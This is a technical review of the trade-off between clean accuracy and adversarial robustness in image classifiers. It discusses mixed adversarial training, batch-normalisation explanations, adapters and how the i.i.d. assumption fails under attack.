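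accuracy under attack = p·v + (1 − p)·u

If the clean error is at most δ, then v is at most δ/(1 − p), and the robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

In this model, if training could minimise error rates directly, the lowest mixed error for a given clean error δ would be αδ + (1 − α)(1 − 19δ). This is linear in δ, so the best choice would be the strong feature alone when the clean weight α is below 0.95 and the accurate but fragile classifier when it is above. No ratio would reliably select a classifier between these two.

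### Do real images behave like this?

The model assumes that an attacker can reverse a large amount of useful evidence within the budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for signs of this in four image datasets. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, defining distance as the largest difference at any pixel.

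| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

Every distance is more than 2ε, though the SVHN figures leave out three duplicate or very noisy examples and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. If whole classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust up to r, because a change smaller than r leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly, and report that dropout narrowed the gap between training and test results.

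They acknowledge that distances within a dataset don't guarantee anything about the whole distribution, and this limitation is serious. In the model with 10,000 weak features, two examples with opposite labels typically differ by more than 5 in at least one weak feature by chance, which is over 40 times 2ε. Any dataset of realistic size from that model would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off is unavoidable in that model.

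Training may not find a perfectly robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of distributions that each allow 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy for any of them, because one fragile feature always predicts the label. But every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family.

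### The finite-data explanation

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) also attributes the tradeoff to limited data, and shows how correctly labelled extra examples can reduce accuracy. It analyzes linear regression with more weights than examples, where training picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

For instance, suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), so the first weight is wrong by 1. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, changes the smallest fitting weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now wrong by only 0.5, but the second, which was right, is also wrong by 0.5. If the first input coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to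 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Enough examples to determine all three weights would remove the problem.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when examples were scarce and reducing it when there were more. A separate analysis that Raghunathan and colleagues cite could reconcile the two results, because in its model the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training first widens with more data and then narrows.

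Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary network first labels a large set of unlabelled images. A second network then trains on the original and the newly labelled images, with a clean loss and a robust loss on each set. It is a mixed loss with more data, and for noiseless linear regression they prove that it never has a higher clean error than ordinary training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

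| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

For PGD training, the extra images added 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 12.7 points under attack. No change of ratio in the experiments above produced comparable gains. But the ordinary network trained with the same unlabelled images, which is the fair comparison, is still 4.6 points more accurate on clean images. The finite-data explanation accounts for a good part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, but these results don't show whether even more data would remove the rest.

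### Methods that report gains on both measures

Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training may come from attacks that are stronger than necessary. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image. A parameter τ sets how many more steps the attack takes after the first mistake, and images that are never misclassified get the full attack. They argue that pushing images far across the decision boundary mixes the classes together in the network's inner layers and makes them hard to fit.

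In tests on two networks by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, clean accuracy kept falling as τ grew, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off once τ passed about 2. Steps beyond that point therefore reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness. The researchers conclude that robustness need not compromise accuracy on clean images. Their curves give less reason for optimism, because at small values of τ, increasing it still raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

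Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, offer another reason for the lost accuracy. Suppose either of two features identifies a class, 60% of images show both, and 20% show only the second. Once a network has learned the first feature, learning the second always helps in ordinary training. In adversarial training, the second feature also gives the attacker something new to exploit on images that show both. In their numerical example, when the network learns the second feature, images that show only that feature contribute a decrease of 0.04 to the average robust error, while images that show both contribute an increase of 0.19. Adversarial training then doesn't favor learning the second feature, and the network fails on images that lack the first. Zhou and Pei counter this with guidance from a cleanly trained model, and report higher clean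 and robust accuracy.

*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, weakens the attack on images near the decision boundary. It also attacks two altered copies of an image, blends the results, and penalizes the network when its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies. Both clean and AutoAttack accuracy were higher than with plain PGD training in five of six combinations of dataset and network. The gains are small. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 went from 82.9% to 83.7% on clean images and from 46.7% to 47.9% under AutoAttack.

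A version built on a stronger baseline reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 51.7% AutoAttack accuracy with a similar network. Its AutoAttack accuracy is the highest of the 12 methods the paper compares. MMA training has the highest clean accuracy, 85.5%, but the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, 37.2%. Methods have improved the trade-off a little, but a developer choosing among these 12 still has to give up some of one accuracy to gain more of the other.

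*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts from a network pretrained on ordinary images and adversarially trains only the parameters with the largest adversarial gradients, about 5% of the total. On CIFAR-10 with a large vision transformer, this beat LoRA, which trains small additions to frozen weights, by 3.0 points on clean images and 2.8 under 20-step PGD. It also beat full adversarial fine-tuning under all four attacks tested. The paper describes the selected parameters as specific to robustness, but setting them to zero cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8% and robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, so the network needs them for both.

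### Changing the ratio after training

With a fixed ratio, a developer has to retrain the network to try a different compromise. Making the clean weight, α, an input to the network avoids this. Each training batch gets a newly drawn α, which is both fed to the network and used in the mixed loss. A small set of extra layers rescales the network's features according to α. After training, the user can raise α when attacks seem unlikely and lower it when they seem likely.

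Hou and Liu's network works this way, except that its extra input is the budget instead of the ratio. The same ResNet-18 behaves quite differently depending on what it expects:

| Budget given to the network | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| 1/255 | 92.9% | 22.2% |
| 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

This avoids training and storing several networks. The trade-off remains because the user has to guess whether an attack is coming, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make that guess wrong. Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown budget to future work.

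Another approach trains a clean model and a robust model separately and averages their class probabilities:

p(x) = (1 − w) p_clean(x) + w p_robust(x)

The weight w can change at any time without retraining. At worst, an attack makes the clean model assign probability 1 to a wrong class, which puts the right class behind by 1. The average still gives the right answer if the robust model puts the right class ahead by more than (1 − w)/w on every allowed input. The required lead is 0.25 with w = 0.8 and 0.67 with w = 0.6. At w = 0.5 or below, no lead is large enough to guarantee the right answer.

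A lower w helps on clean images. Suppose the clean model puts the right class ahead by 0.9 and the robust model puts a wrong class ahead by 0.3. With w = 0.6, the right class leads by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With w = 0.8, it trails by 0.06. The method does well when the robust model has high confidence where it is right and low confidence where it is wrong. It needs two networks at test time.

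Combining models carelessly can sacrifice robustness. In Hou and Liu's comparison, an ensemble with five times the parameters of a single network had 94.5% clean accuracy but only 20.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while a single PGD-trained network had 84.1% and 43.1%.

### Data, scale and the best current results

Larger networks improve both clean and adversarial accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues varied their ImageNet network from half to twice its normal width. Clean accuracy rose with width throughout, and for the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under one-step attacks rose even faster. In the *Robust Alignment* experiments, replacing a ResNet-18 with a wide network raised the accuracy of plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 87.5% on clean images and from 46.7% to 51.0% under AutoAttack. These gains are several times those from the paper's own method on either network.

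Extra data has a similar effect, as robust self-training showed, and the extra images can come from an image generator. An ordinary classifier can label them just as it labels unlabelled photographs. This gives a developer a nearly unlimited supply of training images, though their quality depends on the generator and the labels.

Clean and robust accuracy have both risen substantially since 2017. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack. It beats the 2017 wide network of Mądry and colleagues by 6.3 points on clean images and 29.5 under attack, even though that network was tested only against PGD, a weaker attack. Changing α alone, with the network and dataset fixed, could not have produced these gains. But the model still misclassifies about 13 times as many clean images as the best ordinary classifier in the comparison.

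## Why mixed batches can lose robustness

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Tsipras and colleagues, making half of each batch clean lowered robust accuracy by less than 5 points. The drop can be much larger. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet using 30-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, then tested it against 2,000-step PGD aimed at a random wrong class. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when they trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images, and 39.2% when they trained only on adversarial images.

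They also removed the clean images in stages while keeping all the adversarial ones. The clean weights below are correct if every remaining image counts equally.

| Clean images kept | Clean weight | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under PGD-100 | Under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 0.44 | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 0.38 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 15.3% |
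| 40% | 0.29 | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 0 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |

Under PGD-10, the equal mixture looks better than adversarial images alone on both measures, and only the longer attacks reverse the order. The mixture may be even weaker than it appears in the last column, because its accuracy fell by 5.7 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, compared with 0.4 points for the network trained without clean images.

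In the sweep, robustness was lowest with 60% of the clean images left, so the results support removing all or most of them but not removing only a small share. Removing them all also lowered clean accuracy by 15.7 points. Based on the PGD-2000 figures, the network trained only on adversarial images makes fewer mistakes than the one trained on an equal mixture if attackers alter more than about 46% of inputs.

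Mixed training also depended far more on the strength of the training attack than training without clean images did. When the training attack used 10 steps instead of 30, the mixed model's accuracy under PGD-2000 fell from 20.9% to 3.2%, and with five steps it was zero. Without clean images, accuracy was still 35.9% with five steps. Adversarial logit pairing, which also used mixed batches here, fell from 23.0% accuracy with 30 steps to 3.3% with 10. A weak training attack may therefore explain part of that method's earlier collapse.

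### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille blame batch normalisation. For each feature h inside the network, a batch-normalisation layer computes

output = s · (h − μ)/σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature over the training batch, and s and b are the learned scale and shift. At test time, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training.

The two-domain hypothesis is that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so batch normalisation statistics computed over both describe neither accurately. For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on adversarial ones. In an equal mixture, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is (1 + 4)/2 + 0.25 = 2.75, so the standard deviation is about 1.66. After normalisation, the clean images have mean −0.30 and standard deviation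 0.60, and the adversarial ones have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21, instead of both groups having the intended mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

The remedy is to keep two sets of normalisation layers and share all the other weights. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, describe a training step with this design:

1. Attack the clean batch while the network uses its adversarial layers.
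2. Run the clean images through the network with the clean layers and compute the clean loss.
3. Run the surrogates through the network with the adversarial layers and compute the attacked loss.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights. The shared weights receive gradients from both losses, and each set of normalisation layers only from its own.

Xie and Yuille tried this on ImageNet, along with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image and so never mixes images.

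| Training images | Normalisation at test time | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Batch | 78.9% | – |
| Adversarial only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Equal mixture | Batch, shared | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Equal mixture | Batch, adversarial layers | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Equal mixture | Batch, clean layers | 79.3% | – |
| Equal mixture | Group, shared | 67.5% | 39.0% |

The adversarial layers restored nearly all the lost robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 64.4%. With the clean layers, the same network was 0.4 points more accurate than one trained only on clean images. Separate layers thus let one set of filters act as something close to either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one, without combining the strengths of both. Group normalisation did better in this test, matching the robustness of training on adversarial images alone with 5.2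 points more clean accuracy.

The researchers also retrained only the normalisation layers of trained networks. In the network trained on adversarial images, retraining these layers on clean images for a few epochs raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Retraining them on adversarial images did not make a network trained on clean images robust, and its accuracy under PGD-2000 was still 0%. The shared filters therefore need adversarial training, however the normalisation layers are trained.

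Xie and Yuille found that networks trained on mixed batches with ordinary batch normalisation could stay robust when the perturbation budget was smaller, such as 8 instead of 16. They suggest that smaller perturbations leave the clean and adversarial distributions closer together.

### AdvProp

AdvProp, the method that Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced, uses mixing purely to improve clean accuracy. It trains with both sets of layers and then discards the adversarial set. These are its ImageNet results with five-step PGD and a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale:

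| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.7% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Mixture, shared layers | 73.5% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 79.8% | 85.2% |

Kurakin and colleagues found that mixing reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues found the same for both ResNets when clean and adversarial images shared layers, but with separate layers, mixing slightly improved clean accuracy. Mixing helped EfficientNet-B7, a large and more accurate network, even with shared layers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to their smaller perturbation budget and to larger networks' better ability to represent both kinds of image.

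AdvProp helped larger networks more, as one would expect from a regulariser. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a one-step attack and a perturbation budget of 1. On ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified but unusually hard photographs, AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%.

The effect of training on mixed batches also depends on the kind of network. *RobustART* (2021) reports that batches of half clean and half adversarial images, with a tiny perturbation budget of 0.5/255, improved clean accuracy for two newer kinds of image network, transformers and MLP-Mixers, but reduced it for convolutional networks.

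### Choosing a layer at test time

Getting both robustness and clean accuracy requires choosing which layers to use for each image without knowing whether an attacker has altered it. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both sets of layers on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The clean layers gave 94.9% clean accuracy but 0.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the adversarial layers gave 82.8% clean accuracy and 46.2% under AutoAttack. A detector could try to pick the right layers, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector too.

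One solution is to use the adversarial layers for every image at test time. Waseda and colleagues do this in AR-AT, which uses the clean layers only to improve training. Their ResNet-18 had 87.9% clean accuracy and 52.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the adversarial layers. Switching to the clean layers raised clean accuracy to 92.8% but reduced accuracy under PGD to 2.0%.

Another option is to run each image through both sets of batch normalization layers and take a weighted average of the class scores. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-26 and a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. With all the weight on the clean layers, the network had 69.7% accuracy on clean images and 0% under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial layers, it had 57.1%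 accuracy on clean images and 6.3% under the attack. Averaging allows intermediate settings, but it requires two forward passes and a weight chosen in advance.

### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues doubt that the statistics are the main problem. Using two sets of normalisation layers separates the means and standard deviations, but it also gives the network two sets of learned scales and shifts. The researchers tested each change alone by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and a clean weight of 0.5. Where the network had two sets of either the statistics or the scales and shifts, the table uses the adversarial set.

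| Separate for clean and adversarial images | Clean, 8/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD-10, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 93.70% | 29.86% | 0.48% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 61.84% | 31.67% | 23.14% |
| Scale and shift only | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 60.02% | 30.89% | 23.43% |
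| Statistics only | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 55.91% | 21.92% | 10.64% |

Under PGD-10, the network with shared layers is about as robust as the one with fully separate layers, but under AutoAttack it has almost no robustness, which points to gradient masking. At 16/255, its clean accuracy was also close to the 94.0% of an ordinary ResNet-18, another sign that it had not learned to resist attacks. Mixed training lost robustness here even with the smaller budget, unlike in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments. The datasets differ, but their weaker test attack might also have missed a loss of robustness.

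The ablation does not favour either explanation at 8/255, where separate scales and shifts close 96% of the AutoAttack gap between shared and fully separate layers, and separate statistics close 92%. It is more informative at 16/255, where separate scales and shifts close the whole gap and separate statistics close only 45%. Zhang and colleagues call their work a solid refutation of the earlier claims about statistics, but that is too strong for the results at 8/255.

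At 8/255, switching to the clean statistics at test time raised the "statistics only" network's clean accuracy by 3.7 points to 89.22%, with essentially no loss of robustness (42.95% accuracy under AutoAttack). At 16/255, the network had no robustness at all with the clean statistics.

A scale and a shift can matter so much because a scale near zero switches a feature off. With two sets of these parameters, a network can use a fragile but informative feature on clean images and ignore it on adversarial ones. This fits Zhang and colleagues' two-task hypothesis, in which accuracy on clean images and robustness are separate tasks that compete for the same weights.

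#### More evidence on the statistics

Several other experiments count against the two-domain hypothesis. In one, Zhang and colleagues swapped the statistics during training, so that the network normalised adversarial images with the statistics of clean images and vice versa. The network still had two sets of scales and shifts. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, almost the same as with the matching statistics. If each kind of image needed its own mean and standard deviation, the swap should have lowered accuracy more.

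Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence for two distributions. Xie and Yuille had plotted the running statistics of the two sets of layers and found large differences. But the statistics in one layer depend on the scales and shifts in the layers before it. If an earlier layer has a scale of 1 in the clean set and 2 in the adversarial set, the same image can produce different statistics in later layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both kinds of image, most of the difference disappeared.

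The remaining difference was about as large as the one random noise causes. On an ordinary network, random noise of up to 16/255 lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack of that size lowered it to zero. The shift in the statistics is therefore a poor measure of how harmful a perturbation is.

Separating other parts of the network also helps. Zhang and colleagues kept one set of batch-normalisation layers but gave the network two final linear classifiers. At 16/255, the adversarial classifier had 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.48% for a fully shared network. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from separate output layers, in networks that users can shrink to different widths. The parallel is loose because those layers separate the widths rather than the clean and adversarial images.

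Adding a KL penalty between the clean and attacked predictions, similar to the one in TRADES, raised AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 from 0.48% to 23.60% without any separate parts. Clean accuracy was 68.9%, about 7 points higher than with separate layers. The batch statistics were still mixed, so mixing them cannot be enough on its own to destroy robustness. But a consistency penalty is not a reliable fix, since logit pairing, another consistency penalty, raised Xie and Yuille's ImageNet result by only 2.1 points.

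The two-task hypothesis fits these results better, but it is vague. If the two tasks compete, we would expect moderate accuracy on both. The hypothesis does not explain why the shared network instead learns to resist PGD-10 but fails under AutoAttack.

### Transformers and other per-example normalisation

Networks without batch statistics offer a cleaner test. Layer normalisation and group normalisation compute statistics separately for each image, so clean images cannot distort the statistics of adversarial ones. If mixed statistics caused the collapse in robustness, networks that use these methods should stay robust when trained on mixed batches.

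Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with mixed batches and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy ended near zero when clean and adversarial images shared batch, layer or group normalisation. Giving the two kinds of image separate scales and shifts fixed the problem in all three cases, and for batch normalisation this worked even with shared statistics.

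This contradicts Xie and Yuille's success with group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which accepts any wrong class, whereas Xie and Yuille's attack had to reach one chosen at random. Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 fall in between:

| Network | Normalisation | Clean, all shared | AutoAttack, all shared | AutoAttack, separate scale and shift |
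|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Group | 81.85% | 14.50% | 18.30% |
| ResNet-18 | Layer | 75.12% | 11.80% | 16.90% |
| ResNet-18 | Instance | 92.55% | 1.20% | 16.10% |
| Vision transformer | Layer | 92.21% | 1.84% | 12.44% |

Group and layer normalisation kept most of the ResNet's robustness. Instance normalisation did not, even though it also treats each image separately. Layer normalisation also failed to keep most of the transformer's robustness. Avoiding batch statistics may help some networks, but it is not enough on its own to preserve robustness.

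Rebuffi and colleagues provide the main evidence on transformers at ImageNet scale. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and processes these tokens along with a learned vector called the classification token. In one experiment, the researchers trained a vision transformer of 86 million parameters with two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared the rest of the network between them. They call such small, input-specific parts adapters. Using two classification tokens instead of one added only 768 parameters.

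| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Equal mixture, all shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Equal mixture, clean token | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Equal mixture, adversarial token | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Mixing without adapters left the transformer with no robustness, even though it has no batch statistics to mix. Replacing one token was enough to switch the network between two very different behaviours. Using separate scales and shifts in every normalisation layer gave almost the same results as replacing the token, so where the extra parameters are placed seems to make little difference.

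The training attack took only two steps, and Xie and Yuille's experiments suggest that mixed training is especially fragile when the training attack is weak. A stronger attack might have preserved some robustness in the fully shared transformer. However, the smaller transformer in Zhang and colleagues' table had 33.6% accuracy under PGD-10 and only 1.84% under AutoAttack, even though their standard training attack takes ten steps.

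With adapters, the clean weight α no longer produces a simple trade-off between the two modes. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised both clean accuracy with the clean token, to 83.76%, and robust accuracy with the adversarial token, to 52.19%. Under a stronger set of attacks that includes AutoAttack, robust accuracy with the adversarial token was 49.55%. Training on adversarial images alone did better, with 54.15%.

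Adapters also let the user choose a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness at test time with less computation. Rebuffi and colleagues average the two tokens, using a weight that the user can change without retraining, and call the result an adversarial model soup. Changing the weight gradually trades clean accuracy for robustness, and each image needs only one forward pass. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a somewhat better trade-off but took twice the computation. Averaging the weights of two independently trained transformers failed, probably because the transformers do not share most of their parameters.

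### Training without normalisation layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed normalisation layers altogether. Their method, NoFrost, uses a ResNet that standardises its weights instead of its features, which keeps the features from drifting as they pass through the layers. It trains on an equal mixture with PGD-10, and every image takes the same path at test time. These are the ImageNet results for a ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

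| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only, batch normalisation | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Equal mixture, batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| TRADES, batch normalisation | 49.25% | 14.80% | 6.66% |
| Equal mixture, NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

NoFrost beat the other two adversarially trained networks on every measure in this table, and its clean accuracy was only 2 points below that of ordinary training. The same kind of network had 0% accuracy under PGD after training on clean images, so the architecture alone does not explain NoFrost's robustness.

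The size of the improvement is less certain. Mixing with batch normalisation lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points here, but by only 3.2 points in the AdvProp experiments with a ResNet-50. Those experiments used half the budget, which explains some of the difference, but the baseline may also have been weak. NoFrost's accuracy under AutoAttack was less than half its accuracy under PGD, and Wang and colleagues used a fast version of AutoAttack with only two of its four attacks. Rebuffi and colleagues also say that removing batch normalisation in this way reduces robustness to stronger attacks. The comparison includes no normaliser-free network trained on adversarial images alone, so it does not show whether the clean half of the batch still reduces robustness without normalisation layers.

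## Where the i.i.d. assumption fails

The i.i.d. assumption requires examples to be independent and identically distributed. The two-domain hypothesis addresses only the second requirement, since it concerns a difference in distribution between clean and adversarial images. At test time, an attacker violates both requirements by shifting the input distribution and, in some cases, choosing each input after seeing how the model handled the previous one. Adversarial training also makes examples dependent. Each adversarial example is computed from the current parameters, which depend on earlier training examples, and a mixed batch can contain both an image and a perturbed copy of it.

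### Attackers who repeat a mistake

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points out that attackers can violate both parts of the assumption at test time. They can send unusual inputs, so the test data no longer come from the training distribution. They can also search for one input that causes a mistake and send it every time, so the test inputs are no longer independent. Adversarial training prepares a model for unusual inputs but not for repeated ones.

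*A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) describes a simple case called the test set attack, in which the attacker sends ordinary test images until the model gets one wrong, then keeps sending that image. If the model's clean error is r, the search takes 1/r images on average. With a clean error of 2%, the attacker needs about 50 images to find a mistake, so the total error over 10,000 attempts is about 99.5%. Keeping the total error to 5% would require a clean error of roughly one in 10,000.

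This attack doesn't perturb images, so robustness to perturbations doesn't help against it. Adversarial training can even shorten the attacker's search for a misclassified image, because it often raises clean error. For the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the search would take about 21 images after ordinary training and 8 after PGD training. Mixing clean and adversarial images makes the search slightly longer. In the comparison by Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255, it would take about 4.9 images after training on adversarial images alone and 6.5 after training on half-and-half batches, and either search would be easy for an attacker.

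Certified training has the same weakness. A certificate covers the region around one image, and here the attacker chooses the image. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both account for the worst perturbation of each image, but they average over images as if the attacker received them at random.

Random predictions only partly solve the problem. Suppose a model draws its answer from a fixed list of class probabilities. If the attacker finds an input on which the right class is not the most likely one, the model will get it wrong at least half the time. Goodfellow therefore recommends research on models that keep changing after deployment, but presents this as a direction to explore, not a working defence.

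How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone who tries to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest each time, so a low average error deters them, but someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts can keep trying until one works.

The break-even shares in earlier comparisons are also less useful to a developer when attacks are dependent. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow calculates that, on ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing beats an undefended model if attackers alter more than about 7.1% of inputs. He warns that attackers may target a more vulnerable model more often, so the share of attacked inputs may depend on which model the developer picks. He also warns that a smarter attack could lower either model's accuracy, as later happened to logit pairing.

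### Surrogates that depend on earlier examples

In *On robust overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) define the induced distribution at step t as the distribution of examples produced by drawing a labelled image from the data and attacking it with the current parameters. Each update changes the parameters and therefore this distribution.

The surrogate for one image depends on the images used earlier in training. In the linear example, FGSM would return a different surrogate for the same input if an earlier training example had pushed the second weight above zero.

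If the parameters stay fixed, surrogates for new images are i.i.d. again, because the attack handles each image separately. But this applies only during the first pass through the training set, because from the second pass on, the parameters depend on the images under attack.

This dependence also lets training lower the attacked loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured this effect on ImageNet in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A one-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3 reached, on average, 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. It reached 7% on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on mixed batches with that one-step attack. The mixed-trained network had an error rate of about 36% on one-step attacks computed on other networks, compared with about 27% when the same attack was computed on the network itself.

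Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the surrogates on other, already trained networks whose weights are fixed. The model being trained cannot weaken those surrogates, and their distribution does not change.

### The distance between training and test attacks

Once the surrogates come from fixed distributions, Tramèr and colleagues can borrow a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one distribution and face another. For bounded losses, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

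|training loss − expected loss under a future attack| ≤ disc + 2R + O(√(log(1/δ)/N))

Here N is the number of training surrogates, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the class of models, a measure of its flexibility that shrinks to zero as N grows. The discrepancy distance, disc, measures how different the training attacks are from the future one. For a single training attack, it is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models agree on that attack's surrogates and how often they agree on the future attack's surrogates. With several training attacks, the bound uses the average of their discrepancies.

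Suppose two models agree on 90% of the training surrogates but only 60% of the future ones. The distance is then at least 0.3, so even with unlimited data the theorem would allow a model with 5% error on the training attack to have 35% or more on the future attack.

Tramèr and colleagues prove the theorem only for surrogates from frozen networks, but note that it extends to clean training images, which would count as one more training distribution. If the distance to the future attack is 0.1 for the surrogates and 0.5 for clean images, an even mixture has an average distance of 0.3. Mixing therefore weakens this guarantee whenever clean images resemble the future attack less than the surrogates do, though it would strengthen a similar guarantee for clean test inputs.

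The i.i.d. assumption fails if the future attack depends on the finished model. An attacker who knows the parameters can design an attack around them, and the theorem does not limit how much that attack can differ from the training attacks. The MNIST results are for the kind of attack the theorem covers. For one network, adding surrogates from a single frozen network lowered the highest error under 12 transferred attacks from 10.8% to 6.6%. Its error under FGSM aimed at the network itself rose from 2.2% to 7.0%, but the 2.2% was misleading, because a small random step before FGSM raised that error to 14.8%.

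### Paired losses in a mixed batch

When a mixed batch contains both versions of every image, the two losses from one image tend to be high or low together. Suppose a researcher estimates the average of the clean and attacked losses from 1,000 images, which gives 2,000 losses. Let each loss have variance σ², and let the two losses from the same image have a correlation of 0.8. The average of one pair has variance

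σ²(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9σ²

and the average over 1,000 independent pairs has variance 0.0009σ². An average of N independent losses has variance σ²/N, so the 1,000 pairs are as informative as 1/0.0009 ≈ 1,111 independent losses, not 2,000. In general, n pairs with correlation ρ are worth 2n/(1 + ρ) independent losses.

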